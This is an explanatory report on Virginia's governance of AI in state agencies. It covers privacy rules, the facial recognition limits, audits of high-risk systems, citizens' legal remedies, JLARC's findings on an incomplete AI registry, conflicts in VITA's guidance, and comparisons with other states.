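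AI-705 bars AI systems from passing personally identifying information to third parties. The Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *GDCDPA Compliance Guidebook for AI Systems* treats entering personal information into an AI system as legally equivalent to sending it to a third party, even if the agency has a contract with the vendor. The guidebook draws on analysis by the Attorney General's office. Together, the rule and this interpretation would rule out most commercial AI for any work with personal records. The data governance office evidently does not go that far, since its impact assessment form prohibits such transfers only "without proper authority".

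The guidebook also restricts the use of existing data for new purposes. An agency may use AI to process benefit applications faster, because that is why it collected the data. Training a fraud detector on the same applications is a new purpose, so the agency needs legal authority, a new notice to the people concerned and sometimes their consent. If an agency trains its own model on personal information, the retention schedule for that information also applies to the model, so the agency may eventually have to retrain or retire it.

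The 2026 policy adds protections for data about health, criminal justice, children and people on public benefits. Systems that process these data need extra human oversight, stronger security and regular audits for bias. Agencies must encrypt biometric data, such as fingerprints and faceprints, in storage and in transit.

Agencies must also de-identify training data to NIST standards, and nobody may try to re-identify the people in the data. For statistics, the policy calls for differential privacy "where appropriate". This technique adds random noise so that a published result is almost equally likely with or without any one person's record. Under the standard definition, one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. VITA sets no value for ε, so an agency could add very little noise and still comply.

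AI-704 limits facial recognition to biometric authentication, such as confirming that the person logging in is the account holder. An agency may not use it to monitor, track or keep a record of an individual. But the technical standard exempts "security systems". If that term included surveillance cameras, the exemption would undo much of the limit. VITA's FAQ gives cybersecurity tools and building and industrial controls as examples, which suggests a narrower meaning.

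### Yearly audits of high-risk systems

Each agency that uses AI must name an official responsible for AI data governance and must audit its high-risk systems every year. The audit checks whether the agency used only necessary data, documented consent properly, kept access records and answered people's requests about their data. The results go to VITA and the Secretary of Administration.

The policy does not define "high-risk", but the data governance office's impact assessment form describes a high-risk system as one that processes sensitive personal information, makes or "heavily influences" decisions about people's rights, benefits or opportunities, and could do significant harm if it fails or is biased. The form describes a medium-risk system as one that "informs but does not make decisions".

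Many systems could fit either description. Suppose a tool scores benefit claims for possible fraud and staff investigate the highest scores. The agency could say that the score only informs its staff, or that it heavily influences who is investigated. The second description seems more accurate, but the agency chooses the category itself, and choosing medium risk spares it the yearly audit. VITA would have to adopt a definition to make agencies use the second description.

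### What can a citizen do if an agency breaks the rules?

The policy creates no right to complain, sue or have a decision reversed. VITA can ask for an agency's records, but no breach of the policy, such as a bad audit or a missing disclaimer, carries a penalty. The state can enforce its contract with a vendor, but citizens generally can't because they aren't parties to it.

A citizen therefore has to rely on other laws. The most relevant is Virginia's *Government Data Collection and Dissemination Practices Act*, which dates from 1976. It covers state agencies, local governments, and contractors that run systems of personal information for them. It forbids secret systems of personal information and requires a procedure for people to correct inaccurate records.

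The guidebook applies the act to AI by treating a score or prediction about an individual as personal information. On this view, if an AI system ranks someone on a housing waitlist, that person can see the ranking, get an understandable explanation and challenge errors. A human must review the disputed output, and if it was wrong, the agency must correct it and reconsider the decisions it affected. These protections go considerably further than the policy does, though a court might not accept the office's interpretation.

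If the agency refuses, the person can ask a local court for an injunction, which orders the agency to stop, or for mandamus, which orders it to do its duty. The Code of Virginia's *Injunctive relief; civil penalties; attorneys' fees* requires an agency that loses to pay the costs and reasonable attorneys' fees, but does not provide for damages.

Since 2026, an employee who willfully and knowingly breaks the act's limits on sharing personal information may have to pay $500 to $2,500, and up to $10,000 for a repeat violation. The money goes to the State Literary Fund, not to the person harmed. If the guidebook is right, these penalties could apply to an employee who pastes a citizen's complaint into a public chatbot. But the act allows sharing that is necessary for a "proper purpose", which includes making administration more efficient, so the employee would have a defense.

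Someone who never got a notice that an agency used AI has little reason to use these rights and ask for a score. Failing to give the notice does not by itself violate the act, although hiding a whole scoring system might. The act gives the rights to see and correct records to individuals, so a company whose permit application got a low score can expect the policy's disclosures but probably not access to the score.

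The act also exempts many systems, including those of the courts, the Parole Board and police criminal investigations, and those that social services departments maintain to investigate public assistance fraud. The guidebook's first example of AI-generated personal information is a fraud risk score, but a person flagged by such a score may have no right under the act to see it. The policy requires all AI systems to comply with the act, but that probably doesn't give the person this right, because an exempt system already complies.

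## Have agencies followed the rules?

In November 2025, JLARC told legislators that some agencies had left AI uses out of VITA's registry and so had skipped the approval process. Its staff could not tell how common this was because they had interviewed only a small number of agencies. JLARC criticized the state's oversight of AI again in October 2026, and VITA issued instructions for a new registry the same month.

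### How the old registry worked

Under VITA's instructions from May 2024, an agency had to enter each AI system twice:

1. The ISO registered the system in Archer, a risk management system, using a form with 16 fields, and saved the entry as a PDF.
2. The AITR opened a request in Planview, also called CTP, where the state manages its technology portfolio. The AITR copied in the system's purpose and attached the PDF and a link to the Archer entry.
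3. The AITR and the agency head approved the request in Planview.
4. VITA reviewed the request, and the Commonwealth CIO made a recommendation.
5. VITA emailed the agency's cabinet secretary, who approved or rejected the system by email. The decision then appeared in Planview.

If the system needed a cloud vendor, COV Ramp came next. It covers the vendor's finances and contract terms as well as its security.

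Planview was poorly suited to this job because it treated each request as a project, so the AITR had to enter a cost of zero and give the current date as both the start and the end. VITA's *Higher education AI registration process* (2024) describes a separate route to the Secretary of Education for colleges that did not use Planview. The slides for VITA's *EO 30 agency information session* list an email address for status updates, so a college apparently had to write to VITA to check on its request. The version table in VITA's *Archer User Guide* (2025) shows that the guide did not cover AI until March 2025.

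Under VITA's current FAQ, agencies must also describe their AI in a third system, Ardoq, where they document all the technology they use. They must start doing so in the planning phase.

### What JLARC found in 2025

On 31 October 2025, the registry held over 180 use cases, of which VITA had approved over 90. (One project may have several use cases.) Virginia Mercury reported that VITA put the number of approvals at 112 at JLARC's meeting on 10 November. That would mean about 20 approvals in ten days, compared with about five a month since VITA published its instructions. VITA may have cleared a backlog before the meeting, or the registry may have been behind, since JLARC found that the status of use cases was often out of date.

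Agencies are supposed to register a system before using it, so many of the unapproved entries were probably proposals waiting for a decision. The entries are therefore not evidence that agencies broke the rules.

The missing entries are a bigger problem. JLARC's interviews show that some agencies did not report their AI, but not how many. The size of the registry is weak evidence that many uses went unreported. Its 180 use cases average fewer than three for each of the 65 agencies that VITA serves, at a time when the CIO was telling legislators that every job would involve some kind of AI. JLARC also could not tell whether the unreported uses met the technical standard, and some may be safe.

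The gap exists at least partly because some agencies did not know which uses to include, and VITA's staff did not always help. JLARC's Kimberly Sarte said at the meeting that different teams at VITA might answer the same question differently, depending on when an agency asked. Agencies also complained to JLARC about poorly coordinated systems, too few chances to learn from each other, and the availability of cloud platforms for their projects.

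An agency may also not know that it has AI to register, because vendors often add AI to a product in an update, long after the agency bought it. VITA asks agencies to watch for such updates and warns them about "AI washing", in which a vendor exaggerates the AI in its product.

An agency that discovers an unregistered system faces few consequences. The FAQ says to register the system promptly and get the approvals, but doesn't say to stop using it in the meantime. VITA expects the yearly audits to catch missing entries, but those audits are mandatory only for high-risk systems, and an agency can't audit a system it has overlooked.

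### VITA's reply and the new registry

Robert Osmond, then the CIO, did not directly address the agencies' complaints at the meeting, according to Virginia Mercury. He called the registry a key part of VITA's oversight and said "we've come a long way" in the number of approved uses. The number has grown from zero before 2024, but that growth does not resolve the finding about uses that agencies never submitted.

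JLARC reported that VITA was setting up an AI resource team to give agencies more consistent answers, simplifying the registry, and writing clearer guidance on what to enter in it. Sarte said VITA was also working to establish a central role for AI information.

The new registry arrived eleven months later. VITA's AI page has instructions for it, dated October 2026, and a recording of an information session. VITA now marks its FAQ description of the process in Archer and Planview as "deprecated", so the new registry most likely replaces the double entry. This should remove one of the agencies' main complaints, but it does not change who has to approve a system, which the policy determines.

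A new registry may also be incomplete. If VITA copied the old entries without checking them, it copied the outdated ones too. An agency with a request pending in Planview should confirm that VITA has moved the request.

JLARC's October 2026 report suggests that the guidance was still a problem. *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns* (Mirshahi, 2026) reports that JLARC found unclear rules and no guidance on assessing risk. The Office of Data Governance and Analytics has an impact assessment form that does cover risk and is meant to support an agency's registry entry. JLARC may not have counted the form because VITA lists it only as a resource.

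JLARC also called for risk-based criteria and timely updates, according to Palmer's *JLARC report* (2026). Under the current policy, a tool that transcribes meetings needs the same series of approvals as one that monitors prisoners. Risk-based criteria would let VITA approve the transcription tool quickly and spend more time on the monitoring tool.

### Conflicts in VITA's guidance

The current FAQ still gives agencies conflicting answers, and some of them also conflict with VITA's June 2026 policy:

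| Subject | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where to get approvals | The process in Archer and Planview is deprecated (FAQ) | Agencies must complete approvals in Planview (FAQ) |
| Who approves | The agency head, and the agency's secretary for external AI (FAQ) | The AITR, ISO, VITA, the CIO and the Secretary of Administration (policy) |
| AI embedded in other products | Agencies must register it (FAQ) | Agencies need not register it if the product is standard commercial software (FAQ) |
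| Security tools and embedded AI | The policy and technical standard do not apply (FAQ) | They are exempt only from the approval process (policy) |
| When to update an entry | Continuously (FAQ) | Every year, or with quarterly updates to the agency's technology plans (FAQ) |

The conflict over who must approve a system could do the most harm. An agency that relied on the FAQ might think its own secretary's approval was enough for an external system and never ask the Secretary of Administration. For an internal system, it might not ask any cabinet member. Both outdated approval requirements also appear in VITA's *AI FAQs*, an earlier version of the page, so VITA probably overlooked them when it updated the rest. Only the policy is binding, so agencies should follow it rather than the FAQ.

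VITA's conflicting answers on free chatbots affect what the registry contains. Suppose staff at two agencies use the same free chatbot to summarize public reports. One agency follows the answer that requires approval for any official use and registers the chatbot. The other follows the answer that exempts such summaries and doesn't register it. The registry would then list the chatbot for only one agency, even though both use it in the same way.

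The FAQ also cites the rescinded Executive Order 30 as the basis for colleges' duty to register their administrative AI. The policy contains the same duty, but a college's lawyer could reasonably ask VITA to correct the page.

The FAQ explains embedded AI more helpfully than the policy does. It lists the iPhone, Adobe Photoshop, and online services whose AI a user cannot open separately as examples of exempt products. An agency also doesn't have to register an AI feature that it never uses. Archer itself has an AI module, but the state has left it switched off, so no one has to register it. By this logic, an agency would probably have to register an assistant that its staff can open and question inside their office software.

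An agency that is still unsure can ask its own AI portfolio owner, its strategic partner at VITA, its assigned enterprise architect, the enterprise architecture team, or a general help address. With so many contacts, agencies may well keep getting different answers.

### What agencies use AI for

The uses that VITA has approved range from clerical help to security. JLARC gave three examples in 2025:

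- The Virginia Racing Commission transcribes its hearings.
- The Department of Corrections uses AI to improve the monitoring and security of its facilities.
- VITA was developing a chatbot to help people find their way around its website.

The racing commission's use is easy to supervise if the commission keeps a recording, because staff can check the transcript against it. The use in prisons is the most sensitive of the three, and JLARC did not describe how it works. If it involves cameras with facial recognition, it could conflict with the technical standard's ban on using that technology to track people. The approval suggests that VITA does not count prison surveillance among the "security systems" that the standard exempts, although the department may have registered the system just to be safe.

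Two products reach far more employees. Almost all agencies use Copilot Chat and Smartling.

Osmond also said at the November 2025 meeting that the Department of Transportation uses AI to help decide when roads need paving, and that VITA uses it to write software faster and with fewer mistakes. VITA's FAQ allows AI-generated code only if a qualified developer reviews it before adding it to a system and the agency then tests the whole system before release. Virginia Mercury's account doesn't make clear whether VITA had approved these uses through the registry.

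JLARC's October 2026 report suggested that agencies could also use AI to reduce errors in administering food benefits, according to Scott (2026), in *JLARC*. A mistake there could leave a family without groceries, so such a system would be a much harder test of the rules than a transcription tool.

### The pilots and the task force's report

The public record does not show what became of the $600,000 that Governor Youngkin proposed in 2024 for pilot projects. The Virginia AI Task Force's final report of January 2026 does not mention the money or list the pilots with their costs and results. The legislature may never have approved the money, or agencies may have paid for pilots from their ordinary budgets.

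The report describes some of the work in general terms. VITA encouraged agencies to try AI through training, vendor demonstrations, and pilots. The state also launched a pilot with AI agents, which can carry out tasks in several steps, to help find regulations it could simplify. The task force credits Virginia with streamlining 35% of its regulatory requirements and saving citizens over $1.4 billion a year, but it doesn't estimate how much of this was due to AI.

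The task force reported that over 120 use cases were "being studied or applied" across the state, fewer than the 180 in the registry ten weeks earlier, even though agencies were still adding uses. It probably counted mainly approved uses, since VITA had reported 112 approvals in November. No later count appears to be public. Michael Watson, Osmond's successor, named AI as one of VITA's three priorities in May 2026 but gave no figure for the registry in slides published with JCOTS's *Electronic Participation Policy* (2026).

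The task force was more positive about the rules than JLARC had been. It praised the central registry for preventing each agency from taking a separate approach to AI, and VITA's *Commonwealth AI Strategy Report published by AI Task Force* (2026) highlighted that praise. The task force's chapter on state government does not mention the missing entries that JLARC had reported two months before. The task force recommended updating the approval process to help agencies make the best use of AI. It expected that as VITA approved more uses, agencies could reuse tools that others had already tried.

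The task force also wrote that Executive Order 30 ensures that a human reviews any AI output and makes the final decision. This overstates the rules, because the policy includes a disclaimer for decisions that AI generates, and the technical standard requires a human in the loop only for some processes.

### Can the public see what is in the registry?

People can request registry entries under the Virginia Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). VITA says the information is generally open, because one purpose of the registry is to make the state's use of AI transparent, but the act lets agencies withhold details that would expose security risks or protected data. VITA asks agencies to mark such details when they enter them.

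An agency can remove individual fields and release the rest. A person who asked about the prison monitoring system might learn its purpose but not how the model works or which parts of a building it covers.

Colleges must register AI tools that help them hire or evaluate staff, according to the FAQ. Neither JLARC's briefing nor Virginia Mercury's report on it mentions a hiring tool, so they don't show whether any agency uses or has registered one. A rejected applicant could ask VITA for every entry that concerns hiring. If VITA found none, the agency might still have used an AI tool without registering it, so the applicant would have to ask the agency as well.

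### How Virginia compares with other states

Virginia has the basic rules that most states have. It has policies on responsible use and security, as did 67% of states in a 2024 survey by the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO) that JLARC drew on, and a registry of AI uses, as did 61%. The figures are two years old and don't show how complete the other registries are, so they can't show whether Virginia's agencies comply better or worse than agencies elsewhere.

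JLARC looked more closely at Georgia and Texas, which, like Virginia, get technology services from several suppliers and use a contractor to coordinate them. Both states were centralizing AI oversight and support in their state technology agencies and creating a secure shared environment for testing AI. Such an environment could also help Virginia's agencies, because some told JLARC they lacked platforms for their projects.

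A newer NASCIO report found that states are quickly creating AI leadership roles but that many of these roles lack staff, money and authority, according to StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026). Virginia may have a similar problem. JLARC's call for more expertise, reported by Dickens, suggests that a central AI role at VITA would need more specialists to give agencies consistent answers.
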